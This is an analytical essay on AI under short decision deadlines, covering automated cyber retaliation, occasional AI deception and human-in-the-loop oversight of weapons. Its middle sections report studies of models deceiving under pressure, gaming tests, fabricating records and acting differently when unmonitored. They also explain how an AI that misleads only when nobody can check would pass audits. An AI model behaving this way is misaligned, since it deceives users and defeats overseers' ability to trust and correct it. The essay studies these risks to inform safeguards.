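In an August 2014 *Wired* interview, Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, described a secret National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind. He said it would detect and block foreign cyberattacks automatically, and could also counterattack without human involvement. He objected that attackers often work through computers in other countries, so a counterattack could hit a hospital whose machines someone else had taken over. The agency declined to comment. Snowden's account remains the main public evidence for the programme, and it doesn't establish that the agency ever deployed automatic retaliation.

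Attackers have planted false clues about their identity. Malicious software disrupted the organisers' computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the code matched tools used by a North Korean group. About a month later, the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the match, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A system that retaliated within seconds because of that match would have struck the wrong country.

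Speed also matters less for retaliation than for containment. Once a defender has blocked the hostile traffic, an immediate counterattack usually adds little protection. It could help when an attacker keeps switching between thousands of hijacked machines, because blocking each one may not be enough and disabling the server that controls them might be. But that server may belong to another victim. A company can reconnect a laptop it isolated by mistake, but it can't undo the damage if its counterattack hits a hospital, or stop a government from responding.

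The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from someone else's machine. They had taken over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and directed the attack from there. Software that automatically disabled the apparent source of the attack would have hit that customer. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine while stopping the intrusion. Those logs later helped it reconstruct the attack, and a destructive counterattack might have erased them.

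Identifying the people responsible took another week. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was involved. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but the connection became convincing only on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack. Schneier writes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident would have been an international crisis.

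## Can an AI that deceives only sometimes cause a catastrophe when time is short?

Most of the misleading outputs in the air-defence, market and cyber cases came from errors, faulty equipment or false reports that people had planted. An AI might also deceive the people who rely on it. Even if it did so only now and then, without a steady hidden aim, it might do great harm when time is short, because people may act before they notice that it has contradicted itself and stop trusting it.

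Many automated systems can't deceive anyone. A trading rule or a radar classifier can be wrong, and an enemy can fool the classifier, but neither has information that differs from what it reports. A language model that advises a commander or writes verdicts on security alerts might have such information. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as goal-directed behaviour in which an AI agent misrepresents the real situation. Under this definition, an agent that claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist has deceived, whatever it does in other tasks.

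### The argument and its premises

The argument that occasional deception is enough has four premises:

1. An AI that deceives only sometimes usually gives itself away, because its statements conflict with one another or with the facts.
2. The conflict protects people only if someone notices it before they act.
3. Under a short deadline, people often read one output once and have nothing to compare it with.
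4. Some single actions do great harm that nobody can undo.

If all four hold, one misleading output can lead to disaster even if the AI pursues no goal from one setting to the next.

Whether an AI gives itself away depends on how it is inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

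error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of AI models' error came from bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer every time, and how much came from variance, the scatter between runs. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. They studied errors rather than deception, and the models they tested are now old, but their forecast fits the idea that harm doesn't require a consistent aim.

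Random falsehoods are fairly easy to catch, even in a hurry. Suppose a model gives a false answer in one run in ten. Software could run three copies at once, without delaying the reader, and show the majority answer, which would be false about 3% of the time. All three answers would be false only once in 1,000 cases, so the software could catch nearly every falsehood by flagging disagreements.

Comparing answers from several copies of a model fails to expose deception when the situation prompts it, such as when the model is told to meet a target. Every copy then has the same instructions and may report the same falsehood. An AI that deceives only sometimes is therefore more dangerous if it is honest in most situations but reliably deceptive in a few.

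Noticing a conflict in time matters less when people can reverse the action. An analyst who learns an hour later that an alert was false can reconnect the laptop. Traders who bought on the false tariff report of April 2025 could not undo their purchases, even though the White House denied it within about 20 minutes.

People do not always read just one output when time is short. The crews in the air-defence cases usually had other evidence on their screens or within reach, and the hurried participants in the puzzle experiment still spent 41 seconds on each puzzle. People seem most likely to read just one output when an AI's summary is the only thing in front of them and opening another source would take longer than the time left.

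Catastrophes also tend to require more than one decision. One captain's decision to fire killed 290 people on Iran Air flight 655, but starting a nuclear war would take several decisions. In 1983, at least three more command centres stood between Petrov and any decision to act. Suppose four officers must each accept a false report, and each has a one in ten chance of doing so. If they judge independently, all four will accept it once in 10,000 times. If they all read the same AI summary and have no time to check anything else, all four could accept it as often as once in ten times. Requiring several decisions therefore protects people only if the people making them have different evidence and enough time to use it.

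### How many false actions to expect

The number of false actions to expect is

decisions × misleading rate × pass-through rate,

where the misleading rate is the share of outputs that are misleading. With 10,000 decisions and a misleading rate of 1 in 10,000, the AI produces one misleading output on average. In the earlier model, where each check had a 0.7 chance of exposing a falsehood, an operator with time for four checks had a pass-through rate of 0.008. The expected number of false actions is then 0.008. With no time to check, it is 1.

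| Misleading rate | Four checks | Two checks | One check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 9 | 30 | 100 |

(The table gives the expected number of false actions in 10,000 decisions.)

If misleading outputs occur at random, an expected value of 1 false action with no checks means about a 63% chance of at least one. With four checks, the chance is 0.8%. In this example, removing the checks raises the risk as much as making the AI mislead people more than 100 times as often would.

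Most of those 10,000 decisions would be minor. If only ten could cause a catastrophe and misleading outputs occur at random, the expected number of misleading outputs that affect one of the ten is 0.001, even if nobody checks anything. So when deception is random, the objection that a sporadic falsehood is unlikely to affect a critical decision is a good one.

That argument is much weaker if the AI is more likely to deceive in critical situations. If it misleads its user in one in ten critical decisions, the expected number of catastrophic mistakes rises from 0.001 to 1. A crisis could plausibly make deception more likely, because it brings unusual instructions and conflicting goals, and opponents may be feeding the system false evidence.

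People might also learn to distrust the AI before a crisis, depending on how often it misleads them. Someone who carefully checks 1,000 routine outputs will almost certainly catch an AI that misleads once in 100, but has less than a 10% chance of catching one that misleads once in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need to check about 30,000 outputs and find none misleading. If the AI behaves differently in a crisis, they would learn little about that behaviour even from 30,000 routine outputs.

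Distrust also creates a risk. A crew that has caught the AI in a falsehood may ignore its next warning, and they can't check whether that warning is true when they have only seconds to decide.

### How often current models deceive

Xu and colleagues tested how much the situation affects whether AI models deceive. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts and tools. One version contained only routine instructions. The other added one of four inducements: pressure, such as a penalty or time limit; a reward; an opportunity to deceive because nobody would check properly; or a conflict between goals. In one task, an editor warned that a missed deadline would mean failure and possible replacement.

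| Kind of task | Average deception rate, routine version | Average rate with an inducement | Range across models with an inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% | 27–81% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% | 11–68% |
| Long tasks with many steps | 31% | 87% | 48–100% |

A good record in routine tasks did not predict honesty under an inducement. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of routine versions and in nearly all of those with an inducement. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest deception rate in both versions, but its rate still rose from 1.5% to 48%. These results support the idea that an AI can be honest in most situations and reliably deceptive in a few.

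These percentages can't serve as the misleading rate in the formula, because Xu and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the models. A real control room might contain none of these temptations, or several at once. Another AI, Claude Fable 5, judged most of the results, although it agreed with human reviewers in 97 of 100 cases.

Adding inducements to deceive sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues added them one at a time to tool tasks, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% with one inducement to 19% with four, while explicit refusals rose from 24% to 57%. Xu and colleagues think the combination made the invitation to deceive more obvious. A refusal is better than a falsehood, but an adviser that refuses with 30 seconds left still leaves its user without an assessment.

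*AgentDecept* (2026) also tested agents that use tools. In most models, instructions from an apparent authority accounted for more cases of deception than any other kind of pressure. In one case, a supposed compliance notice told a music assistant to leave out certain songs. The result is relevant to military staffs and companies because they rely on instructions from authority. But the test had different numbers of tasks for each kind of pressure, so the counts don't show that authority causes more deception than the others.

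Models also differ widely in how often they game tests, a related behaviour in which they seek a higher score without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, the security company Gray Swan measured this in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gaming a test isn't always deceptive, but it is when the model reports that it did the work.

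### Does deception add anything to ordinary error?

A commander who acts on a false report suffers the same harm whether the AI deceived her or made a mistake. If errors and deceptions are equally common, equally hard to detect and spread over the same decisions, they count equally in the formula, and the only effect of deception is to increase the number of misleading outputs.

Whether occasional deception causes a catastrophe could depend on when it happens. Suppose two AIs each produce 10,000 outputs, of which people have time to check 9,900. One AI makes mistakes at random. The other is always accurate on the outputs people can check but misleads them on one in ten of the remaining 100.

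| | Random errors | Misleads only when nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading outputs among the 9,900 | About 10 | 0 |
| Misleading outputs among the other 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Falsehoods found in an audit of 5,000 checkable outputs | 5 | 0 |
| Expected false actions | 0.18 | 10 |

(The table assumes that people can make four checks on each of the 9,900 outputs and none on the rest, and that auditors catch every falsehood in their sample.)

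Each AI misleads people about ten times, but the second causes more than 50 times as many false actions as the first and passes the audit perfectly. The audit makes matters worse because its clean result gives people a reason to trust the second AI when they can't check it.

Evidence that current models behave like this is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that inducements produced the least deception in software engineering (37%), where tests can expose a false claim, and the most in medicine and life sciences (74%). They suggest that easier checking may explain the difference, but the tasks differ in other ways too. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were exceptions, deceiving more often in coding than in tool tasks.

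Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which one choice followed a rule and the other expressed a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule between 5 and 50 percentage points less often when a cue indicated that nobody would monitor their answers. Many of these models were small or old, and choosing sympathy over a rule is not deception. The result shows only that models can respond to signs of oversight, an ability an AI would need to time its deception.

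Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went within months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the same level as American models. OpenAI has acknowledged that each generation of its models detects tests more easily, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

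But recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had recognised that it was a test but misjudged its purpose. The models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and in 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but the result still counts against the fear that models generally behave well for auditors and badly afterwards. OpenAI warns that tests can also make models look better than they are in real use.

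An AI could come to mislead people mainly when they can't check, without planning to. Training could cause this by penalising only the falsehoods that graders caught. Ordinary errors might also be more common where people can't check, because developers fix the mistakes they can see. So the timing of false statements doesn't fully distinguish deception from error.

Deception can also interfere with the checks. According to Infobae, OpenAI's automated audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. An agent that controls its own records could create a false log to support a false claim, which doesn't happen when a radar system mislabels a target by mistake. If fabricated records cut the chance that each check exposes a falsehood from 0.7 to 0.3, the chance that the falsehood passes two independent checks rises from 0.09 to 0.49.

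### How models behave when they face a deadline

A deadline might change the AI's conduct as well as its user's. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides publicly declared an action and privately chose the one they took, from a list of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory would win. One side won 11 of these outright by building a decisive lead, six of them well before the deadline. The other nine had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns.

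GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Payne scored the options for escalation, up to 1,000, but didn't show the models the scores. GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (between threatening cities and giving a final warning before a strategic strike) in games with a deadline. Claude's median peak stayed at about 850, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of six with a deadline.

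GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled its opponents. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes instead. It had truthfully declared this, but Gemini could not see the declaration before making its own move.

Claude came closer to the pattern that would defeat an audit. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its declarations 84% of the time. Once it used nuclear signals or weapons, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent who judged Claude by its low-level moves would have trusted it too much. But Claude was bluffing a rival in a game that allowed bluffing, so its behaviour is weak evidence that it would mislead its own user.

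Payne's deadlines also differed from a missile crew's because they limited the number of turns without giving the models less time to think. They tested how models play when they know a game will end soon. A real shortage of time might force an AI to reason less before it answers. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made errors less scattered, so smaller budgets might make an AI's advice more erratic.

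The deadline games also had different scenarios. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another, defeat would destroy the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The simulation also randomly made some choices more extreme to represent accidents. In *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic counts 46 such accidents across the 21 games and objects that Payne included them in the models' totals. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents. But accidents don't explain the whole change, because GPT-5.2 had itself chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and the tactical strikes in the other.

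Other researchers doubt that the deadline, or even the model's disposition, was the main cause of escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from, which contain far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own crisis game, and the models avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect the goals written into such games drive escalation, although they admit a few runs can't settle the question. Payne's deadline games often also made the goal more explicit, for example by awarding all the disputed minerals to whichever side held more territory at the end.

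There is even less direct evidence that deadlines make models deceive more. Xu and colleagues counted time limits as one form of pressure, along with penalties and high expectations. In the tool tasks, pressure produced the least deception of the four inducements for seven of the nine models, while rewards produced the most for eight of them. Pressure still raised every model's deception rate above its routine level, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from time limits.

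Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that models already advise human strategists, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. He recommends testing the same model with and without deadlines. If the deadline caused GPT-5.2's change, officers who had practised with it only in exercises without deadlines would expect cautious advice. In a crisis they might get the opposite, with little time to ask why.

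## Does a human in the loop mean anything when the deadline is seconds?

Governments often respond to worries about fast AI by promising to keep a human in the loop. In June 2026, when Bloomberg asked about new American targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official did not say how long that person would have to decide.

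A "human in the loop" can mean four things: that the person can stop the action, knows enough to judge it, has time to use that knowledge, and will answer for the result. An arrangement can provide one of these without the others, though it is easy to assume all four. An operator with a working abort button can stop the action, but if her screen shows a false label, she doesn't know enough to judge it. A commander who signed the order may have to answer for the result without being able to stop the action or knowing enough to judge it.

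### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that someone oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can change what happens. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what would follow if they stepped in.
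- *Self-control*: they can choose an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted, or too bored to pay attention, may be unable to do.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to prevent the harm.

Sterz and colleagues don't list time as a separate condition, but they say time pressure weakens the first two. Someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough about it, and they may not reach the button if the option to override lasts only a split second.

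They do accept that a split-second decision can be effective oversight. Their example is a person who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. This works because she can see both the robot and the worker, and because a needless stop does little harm. A missile crew usually has neither advantage. It sees a computer's label, and if it wrongly stops a launch, people may die.

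According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An operator who could not have known the label was false is therefore not morally responsible for believing it, even if the log records her approval. They warn that legal responsibility may work differently. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough, so their conditions can be used to identify what an arrangement lacks, but not to establish that it is adequate.

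### Four people who could be the human

An air-defence unit might name any of four people as its human in the loop. The reading estimates in the table assume about four words a second, the rule of thumb used earlier.

| Person | Power | Knowledge | Time | What they could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot within five seconds | Nothing fires without her | The label and whatever is beside it | Enough to read 20 words | Missing an obvious contradiction |
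| May veto each shot within ten seconds | The system fires unless he acts | The same | Enough to read 40 words | Not watching |
| Chose automatic mode an hour earlier | Can change the mode, but does not judge each shot | Expected threats and air traffic | Plenty, before the attack | Choosing that mode and leaving it on |
| Wrote the firing rules | Every unit that uses the rules | Test results and typical cases | Months | Rules that are too broad, or poor testing |

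The person who vetoes may be the weaker safeguard, even though he has twice as long as the person who approves. Suppose each would notice an obviously wrong target 90% of the time when looking at the screen. The approver has to look, because nothing happens until she answers. If the person with the veto is busy elsewhere a third of the time, he will stop only 60% of the obvious mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops and research into job design, recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy, partly to keep them attentive, but that is hard to do when their job is to wait for a rare mistake.

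The officer who chose automatic mode can know things that neither operator has time to find out, such as whether friendly aircraft are due back. But that knowledge goes out of date. In the earlier example, firing at a doubtful track was the better choice if the chance of a real missile was above about 4%. Suppose the officer expects no friendly aircraft, so half of any alarms would be real and automatic fire makes sense. Forty minutes later some aircraft return early, and only one alarm in 50, or 2%, would be real. The crew should then hold fire, but the system will still fire automatically until somebody changes the setting.

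The rule-writer knows nothing about the night the rule will be applied, but may understand the risk better than the operator does. Testing might show that a rule would produce about four false alarms in a campaign like the one in Iraq in 2003, and the rule-writer can decide whether that is acceptable. An operator with five seconds can't tell whether the track in front of her is one of those false alarms. But a bad rule affects every unit at once, as the Patriot's overly generic criteria did before the Tornado shootdown.

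All four people exercise some judgement, but the two operators judge a particular target with little information, while the other two judge a class of targets with much more. An army that says a human is in the loop without saying which of these people it means tells outsiders very little.

### Blame without control

After an accident involving an automated system, the human operator often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. Organisations sometimes arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen unintentionally.

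Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Thinking too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, and its designers had left operators misled about the state of the reactor.

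Elish argues that focusing on the operators hides the choices of designers, managers and regulators, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. This kind of misplaced blame doesn't require a short deadline, since the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours. But a short deadline probably makes it more likely, because an operator with only seconds to act depends even more on what others chose to put on the display.

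Elish also discusses a crash in which seconds did matter. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. American investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to alert the driver early. The driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

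This case is only partly a moral crumple zone. The driver could have stopped the car, and someone watching the road would probably have had time to brake, so she was at fault. But Uber had given her the dull task of watching a machine that usually drove well, and had relied on her to catch whatever it missed. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power, but the design of her job made self-control hard to maintain.

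Investigators likewise mostly blamed the captain for the Gettysburg shooting, although faulty equipment had contributed. An operator misled by an AI might deserve even less of the blame, because they may have no reason to doubt a plausible but false summary.

People with only a nominal role can also feel less involved in the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the drone's crash than participants with a meaningful choice. If that carries over to weapons crews, an approver with no real choice could take the blame without feeling the responsibility that is supposed to make her careful. Salatino and colleagues found that cadets with four seconds to decide felt only slightly less responsible than those with fifteen, so a short deadline may reduce people's sense of responsibility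 less than having no choice does.

### Is approval within seconds a formality?

There are two arguments that a human in the loop is a formality. The first is that a person with five seconds can only read a recommendation and agree with it. The second is more general and would apply even if the person had all day.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having an employee rubber-stamp the result. Fourteen stressed that staff could use their own discretion. Seven required "meaningful" human input, but none of these defined it precisely.

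Green then reviewed research on how well people do this job and concluded that they mostly do it badly. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and jailed more people as a result. Green argues that oversight policies therefore do harm by giving a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and letting vendors and agencies pass the blame to junior staff.

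Many of the people in these studies had far more than a few seconds. If people with more time still oversee algorithms badly, the deadline is unlikely to be the only cause, and extra time alone won't make approval meaningful.

But Green's evidence doesn't show that human approval is useless. He cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Much of the research also measures whether people improve an algorithm's average accuracy, which is a poor test of a safeguard against rare disasters. Reviewers who wrongly overrule good advice 20 times but prevent one massacre lower average accuracy, yet may still be worth having.

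The Cipher Brief argues that there is little point in using the machine if a reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having the reviewer if she doesn't. This dilemma is less severe than it looks, because checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. An AI might search a thousand satellite images for a missile launcher and have a person check the one it selected. This saves nearly all the work and still provides a real check, as long as she sees the image and not just a confidence score. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that reviewers in some settings catch errors, including obvious ones that the AI is bad at recognising, though it says such errors are becoming rarer.

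A quick human check can be valuable when an AI's mistakes are obvious, but it protects far less against deception. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 misleading strike recommendations, and 200 of them contain an error that a person could spot within five seconds, such as a target marker on a hospital. A reviewer who notices nine in ten of those would stop 180 strikes. The other 82% would still go through, which is terrible, but preventing 180 strikes matters. Now suppose an enemy has manipulated the system, or training has taught it to produce convincing falsehoods, so that only 20 of the 1,000 look wrong at a glance. The same reviewer would stop 18.

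A different reply is that the important judgement now takes place earlier, in design, testing and training. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that having a person present can create false security, but she doesn't conclude that machines need closer control in the moment. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the angle more safely than they could, though the pilots remain responsible. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to manage such arrangements because they can test equipment thoroughly and control how their members train and work.

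The catapult shows that direct control isn't always safer, but it is a favourable example. Each launch resembles thousands of earlier ones, engineers understand the process the computer controls, and nobody on the deck is trying to fool the computer. Identifying a target in wartime has none of these features. The Army's failure to adapt Patriot training to automation shows what happens when the earlier work is poor.

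Cowen and Williams combine the two approaches. They would require a person in the loop during testing, training and the first stage of a weapon's use, and move to looser supervision only as a step towards more autonomy. This would let people find a system's typical mistakes while they can still stop them, but it would not reveal mistakes that appear only in a real attack.

Of these positions, the idea that judgement has moved earlier fits the shortest windows best, because nobody can judge an individual shot in a second or two. But the earlier decision should meet the same conditions as approval in the moment. It counts as human judgement only if someone knew how often the system errs, was free to refuse it, and had a reason to reconsider when circumstances changed.

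### A minimum of five seconds

One way to protect the operator's judgement is to guarantee a minimum time for it. After a March 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and vehicles. Commanders could waive it when they had to, and services could set longer times for areas with many civilians.

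The proposal derives five seconds from three other figures. It cites studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation. With more time, their understanding improved steadily up to about seven seconds and more slowly after that. The upper limit of ten seconds comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat. Five seconds falls between the two driving figures and is half the combat figure.

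Americans for Responsible Innovation doesn't name the studies, but the driving figures match an experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Longer viewing made the plans more accurate, with little gain beyond 7 to 12 seconds, but people's judgement of the other cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

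People therefore need about seven seconds to learn where things are, and longer to learn how they are moving. In air defence, crews can often catch a mistake from how a target is moving, as the crews that shot down the airliner and the Tornado could have. The experiment tested only six durations, so the three- and seven-second boundaries are approximate.

Drivers are an imperfect model for weapons operators in other ways too. A driver sees the road directly and decides what to do next, while a weapons operator has to judge whether the picture a machine gives is true. But an operator who has followed a track for ten minutes already knows the scene and may need less time than a driver who has just looked up from a book.

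The combat figure measures the harm of looking at old information. In the research that the proposal describes, position reports that were about ten seconds late made it harder to identify who was who. That doesn't show that ten seconds of thought does harm, because the display can keep updating while the operator thinks, and the newer data may settle the question. There can be good reasons not to wait, such as a target that is about to fire, but they don't come from this research.

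The evidence supports allowing more than three seconds but gives no particular reason to stop at five. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes five seconds as a minimum and admits that it would not have solved the Tornado case, where it puts the window at less than ten seconds. By the British board's better figure, the missile crew had twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired, which weakens the case for five seconds.

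The exemptions matter more than the exact number. The proposal exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from rockets within milliseconds, and the guns that shoot down mortar shells, because any delay would defeat their purpose. But these systems have the shortest decision windows, and the exemption depends on knowing that the target is a munition. The crews in the two Patriot shootdowns and the Gettysburg case thought they were firing at missiles, so they would have believed the exemption applied, and the rule would not have slowed them.

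The rule would also have little effect on slower targeting. The anonymous source who described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender would already have met the five-second requirement. The proposal also doesn't explain what happens when several recommendations arrive together. If one clock runs for ten of them, the operator gets half a second for each. Nor is it clear whether a person must approve the strike after five seconds, or whether the machine may fire if nobody objects.

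In the rule's favour, the delay would often make little difference to the fighting. The proposal opens with a fast attack boat approaching an aircraft carrier. At 40 knots, such a boat covers about 100 metres in five seconds, which would rarely decide the battle. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that an enemy without such a rule could gain an advantage in faster engagements. The rule would mainly stop armed forces from building weapons that attack people or ships at machine speed when the situation doesn't require it, and would do much less to ensure that anyone thinks during the five seconds. Such a rule would be easier to pass before these weapons are common.

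### What the rules require

No major rule on human control sets a minimum time for a person to decide. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot, so any of the four people in the table might satisfy it.

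The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development starts and again before the military uses it. Like the five-second proposal, the directive sets its lightest requirements where there is the least time to decide. It doesn't require this review for some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people.

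It also sets looser requirements for software that only recommends targets, because a person still makes the final choice, even if that person has five seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A narrow definition would leave the fastest human approvals outside the strictest review.

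The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to Senator Gallego's office, the memorandum tells the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early October. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules, though the panel's vote does not make them law.

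In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. If human judgement has moved from the moment of firing to the testing and approval of a weapon, as Kahn argues, then shorter testing also removes some of the judgement that was supposed to replace the operator's.

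Military doctrine is moving in the same direction. The targeting doctrine approved by the military in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg describes current practice as a human starting each action. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, but relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon official's assurance about a human in the loop concerned present practice, so it is consistent with the doctrine but doesn't guarantee that the practice will last.

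Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific about what an overseer needs. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must enable overseers, as far as circumstances require, to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list, but point out that it mentions only the system's output, although an overseer may need to understand the input just as much. For example, a radar operator who understands exactly what a label means still can't tell from it that the radar has the wrong bearing.

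Article 14 doesn't require that people have enough time to do any of this. Requiring them to be aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since someone can know about the bias and still have no second source to consult. The article comes closest to requiring a cross-check in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But if both look at the same blurred image, they may make the same mistake.

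The Act is now law, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet, and they will barely cover the fields where decisions have to be made fastest. Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a system built for an army comes under the Act if police or another civilian body starts to use it. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading, and financial regulators have separate rules for trading programs. The Act's preamble leaves out tools that serve only cybersecurity.

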